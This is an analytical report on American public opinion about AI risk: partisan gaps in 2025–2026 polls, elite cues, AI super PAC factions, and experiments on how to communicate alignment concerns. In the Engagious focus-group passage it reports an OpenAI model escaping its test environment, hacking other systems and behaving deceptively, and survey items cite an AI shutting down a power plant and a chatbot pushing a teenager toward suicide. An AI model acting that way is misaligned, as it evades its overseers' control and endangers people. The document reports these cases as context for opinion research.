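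The most serious doubt is whether worldviews cause people to see risks differently. In the nanotechnology experiment, the researchers decided at random who would read about benefits and risks, so the reading did affect opinions. But they could not assign worldviews at random, so something else that differs between individualists and communitarians, such as education or trust in business, may explain why they reacted differently. The gap between white and Black participants grew by 0.39 points, while the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians grew by 0.32. Braman and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, because race and worldview are related, but it would also be consistent with Black Americans having their own reasons to distrust new technology. The estimate for Black participants is especially uncertain, since there can't have been many of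 them in the smaller group.

Lord tried to test whether worldviews affect perceptions of risk by changing people's worldviews. In an experiment with 594 participants, some received material meant to make them more egalitarian, along with a reminder of their own mortality. Psychologists have found that such reminders can make people hold more firmly to their values. These participants' scores for hierarchy and individualism did not differ from the control group's, and neither did their perceptions of risk. Because the worldviews didn't change, the experiment can't show whether changing them would affect perceived risk.

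Supporters of the theory can say that a few minutes' reading shouldn't change an outlook formed over a lifetime. That is probably true, but it also makes their central claim very hard to test by experiment. A follow-up survey could help. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured worldviews in 2021, so alarm at later AI systems can't have caused those answers. If the answers predicted how much the same people fear losing control of AI today, reverse causation would no longer be a plausible explanation, though education, race and other background differences still might be.

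## Party and ideology in the United States

In late 2026, Republicans and Democrats wanted much the same basic rules for AI. They differed more over how dangerous AI is and how much safety they would give up to stay ahead of China, and most of the difference over the danger was new. Voters can also disagree about whom they trust to enforce the rules. The last version of the two-camp claim, that one American party worries about AI catastrophe and the other dismisses it, covers only the disagreement over danger.

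### Worry

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. In September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

In 2023 both groups were close to the national average. In April, soon after the open letter asking for a pause, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In November, 43% of the 1,989 adults YouGov surveyed were that concerned.

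Chance is a poor explanation for the 19-point rise among liberals. Even if only 100 liberals had answered in each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points. A change in who uses the label "liberal" is also a poor explanation. Suppose a quarter of adults call themselves liberal and a third conservative, and no one's level of worry changed. For the national total to stay the same, concern among everyone else would have to fall by about 10 points as worried people left that group to call themselves liberals. Some of this may have happened, but no other poll suggests that concern fell that much among moderates.

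Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats about AI in general. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. Democrats' concern had grown steadily from 31% in 2021. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI.

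Several polls in 2026 report results by party. Early in the year, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and in late May YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. In July, the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) published a survey on whether AI is risky for society. In late September, AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, asked about the pace of AI development.

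These questions set very different thresholds, so the gaps in percentage points are hard to compare. One way to compare them is to assume that worry follows a bell curve with the same spread in both parties, and that people say yes when their worry passes some threshold. If 76% of Democrats say yes, their average worry is 0.71 standard deviations above the threshold. If 54% of Republicans say yes, their average is 0.10 above it, so the parties are 0.61 standard deviations apart.

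| Date | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 51 | 50 | 0.03 |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46 | 37 | 0.23 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71 | 66 | 0.14 |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin-Madison) | 85 | 84 | 0.04 |
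| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53 | 29 | 0.63 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76 | 54 | 0.61 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was small until July and much larger in late September. Stricter question wording alone can't explain the increase. If the gap had already been 0.63 in July, when 84% of Republicans called AI at least somewhat risky, about 95% of Democrats would have done so, but only 85% did. However, the polls asked different questions, and answering "very serious" may reflect how strongly people like to express themselves as well as how worried they are.

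The two questions about pace are the most alike, and the change between them was mainly among Republicans. The share of Republicans saying "too quickly" or "too fast" was 66% in YouGov's poll and 54% in AP-NORC's four months later, while the share of Democrats rose from 71% to 76%. Part of that difference may come from the polling methods, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC recruits its panel at random. The gap between the parties within AP-NORC's poll is clear, at 22 points, give or take about 6 based on its margins of error for each party.

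Even with a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, the two bell curves overlap by about 76%. A gap of that size is also smaller than the partisan gaps on some other worries about technology. In YouGov's survey from early 2026, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, while 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about its effect on economic inequality. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%. Concern about the end of the human race differed by 9 points, one of the smaller partisan gaps in the survey.

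### Rules and safety standards

The parties agree more about what the government should aim for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC's account of its poll, reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans say the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults gave high priority to human control. Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, and Republicans about growing the economy and competing with other countries.

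*Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September to choose between safety and innovation. Eighty percent of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans put safety first, while 18% of Republicans chose innovation.

Most Republican voters also want some regulation. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that 13% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to follow.

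Lopsided national totals can also show agreement between the parties. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards. If Republicans and people who lean Republican are 40% of adults, at least 65% of them supported the standards. Even if the 14% who opposed the standards or gave no answer all belonged to that group, its supporters would still make up 26% of adults.

A day earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI.

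Agreement this general is easy to get, because hardly anyone opposes human control of AI. It is a poor guide to whether the same people would accept a licensing system, a ban on certain models or a moratorium, and voters might split by party once a specific bill had a sponsor. But the results do rule out the simplest partisan divide, in which one party's voters want rules and the other's want none.

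### Trust in regulators

People who want AI rules may still doubt that the government will write good ones, and this doubt differs greatly by party. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Eighty-one percent of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China.

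Each party's trust in the government to handle technology seems to depend largely on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI. The party in the White House had changed, and it is unlikely that the civil servants who enforce technology rules had changed enough to explain the reversal. In the YouGov survey from early 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, which fits this explanation.

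Democrats who distrust the government to regulate AI do not necessarily oppose regulation. A CBS News poll found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a figure that had barely changed since 2023, even though the parties had switched positions in Pew's surveys.

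Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. The Greek Courier (2026) reports the results of an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March (The Washington Times, 2026). Fox News (2026) asked a similar question in April.

| Which party is better on AI? | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Neither (%) | Both the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March 2026 (The Greek Courier) | 19 | 20 | 33 | 24 |
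| Fox News, April 2026 (Fox News) | 51 | 46 | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 23 | 21 | 39 | nearly 20 |

In the Fox News poll, nearly everyone picked one party as better on AI, which makes the country look evenly divided. When NBC News and AP-NORC offered answers other than the two parties, more than half of respondents chose one of those. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten in each party thought neither was.

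Other September polls differed on which party was ahead on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while a YouGov poll that month put Democrats ahead among likely voters. These mixed results probably mean that voters haven't firmly linked the issue to either party.

### The lead over China

Republicans and Democrats may disagree more sharply about whether to risk the lead over China for safety than about the danger itself. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to Politico's September poll split on whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, if that meant possibly falling behind China. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping the lead.

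The public had looked far more united nine months earlier, in December 2025, when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including a majority of every group, though Democrats and liberals chose it more often than Republicans and conservatives.

The wording of the questions is a more likely reason for most of the difference than a shift in opinion between the polls. Fox News presented caution as an attractive option without saying that the United States might lose its lead, while Politico mentioned that risk. A voter can prefer careful development but object to it if China gets ahead as a result. AP-NORC's poll fits this explanation, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with China as highly important, although slightly under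 half of all adults did so.

People can disagree about whether to slow AI development or protect an American lead without either side thinking AI is safe. Of two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, one may want to slow down because of that risk. The other may think Chinese companies will build the dangerous system anyway, with fewer precautions, and conclude that an American lead is safer. Politicians can therefore divide voters over AI without persuading anyone that the risk is imaginary.

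### How elite cues work

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure about what their side thinks. Few voters have time to study AI policy, but most know which politicians they like and can adopt those politicians' positions without doing their own research. They may do this to save effort or, as in identity-protective cognition, to keep their views in line with their group's. If the two parties' leaders take opposite positions, their voters' opinions diverge even though neither group has learned anything new about AI.

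To follow a party's cue, voters have to hear it and recognize it as their party's position. They are more likely to follow it if the party's leaders agree, because a supporter who hears two senators contradict each other can follow either. The theory therefore predicts that opinion moves after the cue, that partisans who follow politics closely move first, that independents move least, and that a united party moves its voters more than a divided one.

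A similar gap can arise in three other ways. Events may alarm everyone, but people on one side more. Voters may become more afraid of a technology when politicians they distrust are in charge of it. Or voters' opinions may change first, and politicians' speeches may follow them.

### The politicians' signals in 2026

Trump gave the clearest signals. His administration had favoured faster building and lighter regulation since taking office in January 2025. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading labs called for slower development. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump responded on 13 September by blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

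Trump later softened his position. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

Other Republicans were divided over AI risk. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that labs worried about the pace of development could slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument. But Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said development must slow down, citing the warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Senator John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and report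 them.

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted their ban on superintelligence, Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to summon witnesses, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to open its models to federal review. Basu also reports that Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

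Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe an analysis of almost 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 Democrats who might run for president. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the analysis and has an interest in finding that attention to the issue is growing, though counting words leaves limited room for bias.

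Those Democrats' press releases concentrated on data centres and on banning phones in schools. A voter who took cues from them would learn to dislike AI companies and their electricity use, but would hear relatively little about losing control of a superintelligent system. That voter might still become more worried about extinction, since worries about AI tend to rise together.

Republicans may not have taken in much of Trump's message by mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, whose fieldwork began the day after the "hoax" remark, 77% of Republicans approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were not sure. Asked what Trump prioritizes in AI, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves, at least 45% of Republicans did so without thinking that Trump shared that priority.

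### Campaign money and six factions

The midterm elections in November gave voters another set of signals. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, divides the people trying to influence AI politics into six factions:

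- The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance and thinks regulation protects established companies and helps China. Its committees, including the Leading the Future network, spent $27.9 million. Large donations came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- AI Safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading labs. Its main network, Public First, supported candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind it.
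- AI Populists think the main problem is who controls AI. They want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it, and to make Democrats the party that opposes the industry. Together with AI Safety they spent $44.4 million.
- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the big technology companies. They had no committee of their own but turned against data centres as voters.
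- AI Ethics has some influence on policy but spent no money on campaigns.
- Pragmatists work on the wording of bills and also stayed out of campaigns.

A website that tracks this campaign money sorts committees into two categories, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". That is adequate for accounting, because the money has to help or hurt a candidate, but "pro-safety" combines groups with conflicting aims. AI Populists want AI-industry money to be a political liability, while the AI Safety network depends on it. AI Populists are also allied with MAGA Populists against data centres, though the two groups usually vote for different parties. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots across ten states.

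Gage, a practitioner, sorts activists into six factions rather than two camps. Gage chose these categories without surveying how many people belong to each or to several, and another observer could defend four factions, or nine. The typology is better evidence that the two usual labels hide real conflicts than that there are exactly six positions.

The election results are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Four Democrats supported by Public First won, while four of its five Republicans lost. AI Populists count 11 victories against 11 targeted candidates, but Jon Husted was on two committees' lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the nine would probably have lost anyway, as Gage also warns.

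AI seems to have been more salient to voters in November than in the middle of the year, when few named it as a top issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The exit poll is not directly comparable with the earlier poll, because it did not ask people to rank AI against other issues and it included data centres, which affect local electricity bills. But some increase is likely after months of advertising and news coverage, and politicians' cues have more effect on issues that voters have heard about.

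### Sorting, polarization or neither

Liberals and conservatives have begun to differ in how much they worry about AI. In 2023, they were about equally likely to fear that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about this, compared with 44% of conservatives.

Attitudes have also polarized somewhat, but conservatives did not move toward dismissing the danger, and 44% of them were still concerned. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives might count as substantial, but nearly four in ten liberals were not concerned, so neither group comes close to the internal agreement that DiMaggio and colleagues require for a party split.

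There is little sign of either process on the basic aims of policy. The parties clearly differ in how much they trust the regulator, but that gap has already reversed once and could do so again after the next presidential election. The disagreement about China looks more durable because it reflects different priorities, though nobody has asked the same question often enough to show whether it is growing.

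The third version of the two-camp claim is therefore wrong about voters in 2026, though less so than in 2025.

### Whether cues explain the timing

The slow changes before 2026 only partly fit the cue explanation. Republicans' concern about AI in daily life fell by 9 points between Pew's surveys in 2023 and 2025. Trump returned to office between the two surveys and embraced AI, and Republicans may have followed him. They may also have felt safer because their party was in charge of AI policy. Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points from 2021 to 2023, when their party held the White House and its leaders were not campaigning against AI. The release of ChatGPT explains that rise better.

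YouGov's figures on extinction don't show when the later change among liberals happened, because they compare only 2023 and September 2026. Some of the party gap probably existed before the autumn, given the 9-point difference over "a technology" in February and March, though respondents to that question may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Likely Democratic candidates were mentioning technology more often over the same months, but Mills and Curi describe them as joining an existing wave of public hostility to AI. If so, the politicians were at least partly following their voters.

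September provides the best evidence that cues from party leaders shape opinion, but the effects of that month's events are also the hardest to separate. The lab leaders' warnings, Trump's dismissal of them and the Democrats' response all came within a few days, and the polls with the widest party gaps came in the following two weeks. The warnings alone should have made Republicans more worried too, or at least no less. If the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast really fell from 66% to 54%, Trump's message is the most natural explanation.

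Two opposite effects could explain why the share of conservatives who feared the end of humanity stayed at 44–45%, even though Trump's cues should have lowered it. The warnings may have made conservatives more worried while their party's leaders made them less so. Among liberals, the warnings and the party's leaders pushed in the same direction. Together, these effects would produce the pattern in YouGov's data, in which liberals' views changed and conservatives' did not. This explanation is plausible, but the steady figure among conservatives is weak evidence for it.

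Trump's change in tone offers a better test of whether Republicans take their views on AI from him. If they do, those who heard his remark on guardrails should have become more open to regulation since early November, with no similar change among Democrats. If they were responding to the warnings or to AI itself, the remark should have made little difference. Researchers could also test this in an experiment by randomly assigning Republicans to see the "hoax" remark, the remark on guardrails or neither, then asking everyone how worried they are and which rules they support.

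## Communicating alignment concerns without polarizing them

People who want to warn the public about AI can choose their own messages, messengers and allies, though they can't control what presidents say. Most of them want the public to understand the risk accurately, to worry about it enough to act, and not to split over it by party, but these aims can conflict.

In a poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans put the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. The median AI researcher said 5% in 2023. A message that brought the public to the researchers' median would leave people better informed about expert opinion but less worried. A message that raises concern in both parties can also widen the gap between them. If it raises concern by 20 points among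 Democrats and 5 among Republicans, the difference between the parties changes by 15 points.

Most studies of messages about AI risk measure concern or willingness to act. Hardly any test whether people understand the risk better afterwards, and few report results by political party.

### Asking the same people before and after

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyzes the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed a survey both before and after. These respondents' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose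 from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The study had no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people who have just heard a warning may feel they ought to agree with it. The audience also thought catastrophe about as likely as not before the talk, so the result is weak evidence of how sceptics would react. The survey had no question about political party.

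Kestin and Soares interpret the change as people updating their beliefs, partly because confidence also rose. It rose most among those with little familiarity, by 0.80 on a five-point scale. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could also make newcomers more confident than they should be, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also questioned Americans before and after they read about AI. The 97 people who read articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms came away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The articles hurt AI's reputation without clearly getting across the central concern of alignment research.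 (The questions about control were different before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.)

Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms such as "think". The wording made little difference, at least in a single session.

In a pilot study by Wilson, 79% of respondents said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with educational material. This is weaker evidence still, because it relies on people to report their own change of mind.

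### Randomized tests of fear, hope and argument

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) is the most informative test of tone. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and emphasized efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

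The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, even though readers found it less credible. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because it made regulation seem more likely to work, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance.

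The best tone may therefore depend on whether a campaign wants alarm, a pause or a regulator. Roniger wrote only one article of each kind and warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Roniger also notes that Republicans saw more risk than others but supported regulation less, so persuading them that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make them support it.

Stories about individuals seem to work better than statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more than those about the scale of the problem. The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was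 about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent.

Abstract arguments have much less effect. AI Impacts showed each of about 500 people one of eleven short arguments, after which 20% raised their estimate of the risk and 15% lowered it. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the arguments had no effect. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", but the reversal suggests that a one-sided message may lose its effect once people hear the other side.

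### Which dangers move people to act

Many campaigners now advise against starting with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would best persuade them to do something about AI, such as sign a petition. Respondents saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs came first on average and messages about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last.

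This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if every theme would persuade people. It also measures what people expect to persuade them, which may differ from what actually does.

A British trial by the research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring behaviour. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and more than a quarter then signed a real petition for regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, in which case the 14 doesn't mean that extinction barely moved people.

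Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the weak response to extinction with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. They didn't test this explanation, and 21 laboratories failed to find the effect when they repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4. Roniger's results don't fit the theory well either, since the frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a pause.

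The forum post also says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. But Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and colleagues cite its 2025 survey as showing concern "holding steady" at around 60%. Until somebody explains the difference, the reported drop is poor evidence that talk of extinction puts people off.

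Appeals to catastrophic AI failures win more support when the question is about law. Toscano and Stone (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against blocking state AI laws. Sixty-nine percent wanted major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% for one whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People may want the law to cover a loss of control even if the risk of extinction doesn't persuade them to sign a petition.

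A real incident may also make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants registered their reactions to a script as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. This script worked much better and horrified many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no numbers, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement.

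### What vaccines and climate change add

Dan Kahan argues that how people first hear about a danger can determine whether they divide over it. His best-known example compares two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. In 1991 American health authorities recommended hepatitis B shots for all infants, and most states later required them for school without much dispute. Parents generally heard about the vaccine from their doctors. The HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, at first only for girls and young women, and its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied states to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore learned about it from news of a political fight.

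The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two vaccines, and they differ in several ways. Babies can catch hepatitis B from their mothers, while the HPV vaccine is for adolescents, so sex is hard to keep out of the discussion however quietly doctors introduce the vaccine. A vaccine that is introduced calmly can also become controversial later. In December 2025, a federal advisory committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby.

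Better evidence comes from an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans that Kahan and colleagues published in 2010. People were most divided over HPV vaccination when the experts on each side seemed to hold the cultural values associated with that side, and less divided when the experts seemed to hold the values associated with the other side.

Health campaigns have long used fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that these appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who receive the message will score above the median of those who don't. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and the appeals worked better when they also described an effective action. Unlike a smoker, who can quit, an individual can do very little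 about superintelligence, which may be why Roniger's hopeful article did well on regulation.

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested fear on a larger scale, as one of 11 climate interventions tried on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotion increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the 11 got people to put more effort into a task that funded tree planting, and the benefits were mostly limited to people who weren't climate sceptics.

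News of a protest can also bring its issue to mind. boiledfrogs reports in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* that 2,573 British adults who had just read an article about a disruptive environmental protest were more likely to mention the environment as an issue than 649 who hadn't. This immediate reaction may not last.

Climate researchers also divide the public into audiences. The best-known scheme, Global Warming's Six Americas, runs from the "alarmed" to the "dismissive" and includes a "disengaged" group that has thought little about the subject. It helps campaigns decide whom to address, but most of its segments are levels of concern, as Rafe and colleagues' four classes seem to be for AI. A campaign that treats the segments as six opposing groups may exaggerate how much they disagree.

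Experiments give little support to the common fear that warnings will harden sceptics' views. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler did report that correcting a false belief about Iraqi weapons strengthened it among conservatives. But Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no case of this "backfire effect". In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, Guess and Coppock (2020) found that people on both sides generally shifted their views toward the evidence they read.

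That differs from the nanotechnology experiment, in which people with different values moved slightly apart after reading the same text. The later studies are larger and cover more issues, so I expect an accurate message about AI to move Republicans and Democrats the same way, though perhaps by different amounts. Signals from party leaders are more likely to cause division than the arguments themselves.

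### How good the common advice is

Of the usual recommendations, using varied messengers has the best support, though most of the evidence comes from other issues, including the HPV experiment, which tested the idea directly. For AI, the main evidence is Engagious' finding that company leaders failed to convince conservatives. Toscano and Stone asked voters about statements by well-known people, with the names removed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must cultivate "moral discernment", compared with 32% who agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI is a moral obligation. Because voters didn't see the names, the results show how popular the statements were but can't show which messengers are persuasive.

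Fair evidence also supports leaving party labels out. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. When a short message first told participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, the conversation changed their minds 28% less. A campaign can't remove every label, however, because voters already know which party public figures such as Bernie Sanders side with.

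Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to explain how alignment fails before describing a catastrophe. That order makes sense if the aim is understanding, since someone who has heard only about the catastrophe can't judge whether it is plausible. The explanation can also build on what many people already know about AI errors. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, 74% knew that an AI's answer can be wrong even when it sounds definite, and 53% had come across invented answers themselves. But a factual mistake is very different from a system that resists control, so the explanation also has to cover how such resistance could arise.

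Linking extinction to present harms probably gets more people to act on AI, but there is little evidence that it makes them understand or fear extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes starting with chatbots and children, in the expectation that parents will go on to learn why nobody can make these systems completely safe. Its one precedent, chosen because it succeeded, is the campaign after the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, which began with harmful content on social media and contributed to the much broader Online Safety Act.

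It also matters how closely a present-day harm is linked to alignment. A chatbot that encourages self-harm despite its developers' efforts to prevent it is a real, if small, alignment failure, and the same weakness could be far more dangerous in a more capable system. A data centre's excessive water use is not an alignment failure, and people who join a campaign over it may be satisfied once the company builds elsewhere.

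Stating probabilities and uncertainty is necessary for informing people, but it may reduce alarm. In AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising concern. It stated that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, and one commenter suggests that people with higher estimates moved them toward 5%. If so, the argument failed to raise concern because it informed people. Admitting uncertainty is unlikely to destroy trust, however. In five experiments on other subjects, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly.

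*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that messages about scientific agreement increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Such messages inform people only when scientists agree, and scientists disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

The case for tailoring messages to people's values is weaker than its popularity suggests. Argyle et al. (2025) used language models to write political messages customized to each reader, and these were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two experiments had nearly 3,700 participants, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

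Tailoring a message to an audience can create a party gap. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, found that 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release. Government testing on national-security grounds had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. The security framing, which might be expected to appeal to Republicans, thus had less support in both parties and a gap of 9 points. The two proposals differ in more than their framing, so the poll only suggests that framing caused the difference. Specific proposals may be safer, since Engagious found conservatives more receptive to them than to "more regulation" in general.

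### Is tailoring manipulation, and does alarm mislead?

Critics of tailoring messages object that it selects arguments for their effect on the listener rather than for their truth and importance. Engagious describes a plan to start with people's current worries, "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. The consultancy Teneo offers similar methods to people who want AI to be popular. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) reports a randomized test of which arguments shift British attitudes to AI. If both sides choose messages this way, the public will hear the arguments that test best.

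The usual reply is that everyone adapts their arguments to their audience. A doctor who tells a runner about lung capacity and a parent about second-hand smoke isn't manipulating either. That seems right as long as the speaker believes each argument, thinks it is a good reason for the conclusion, and would be happy for each audience to hear what the others were told. A campaign fails this test if it promises conservatives that safety rules will preserve the lead over China and promises liberals that the same rules will slow everyone down.

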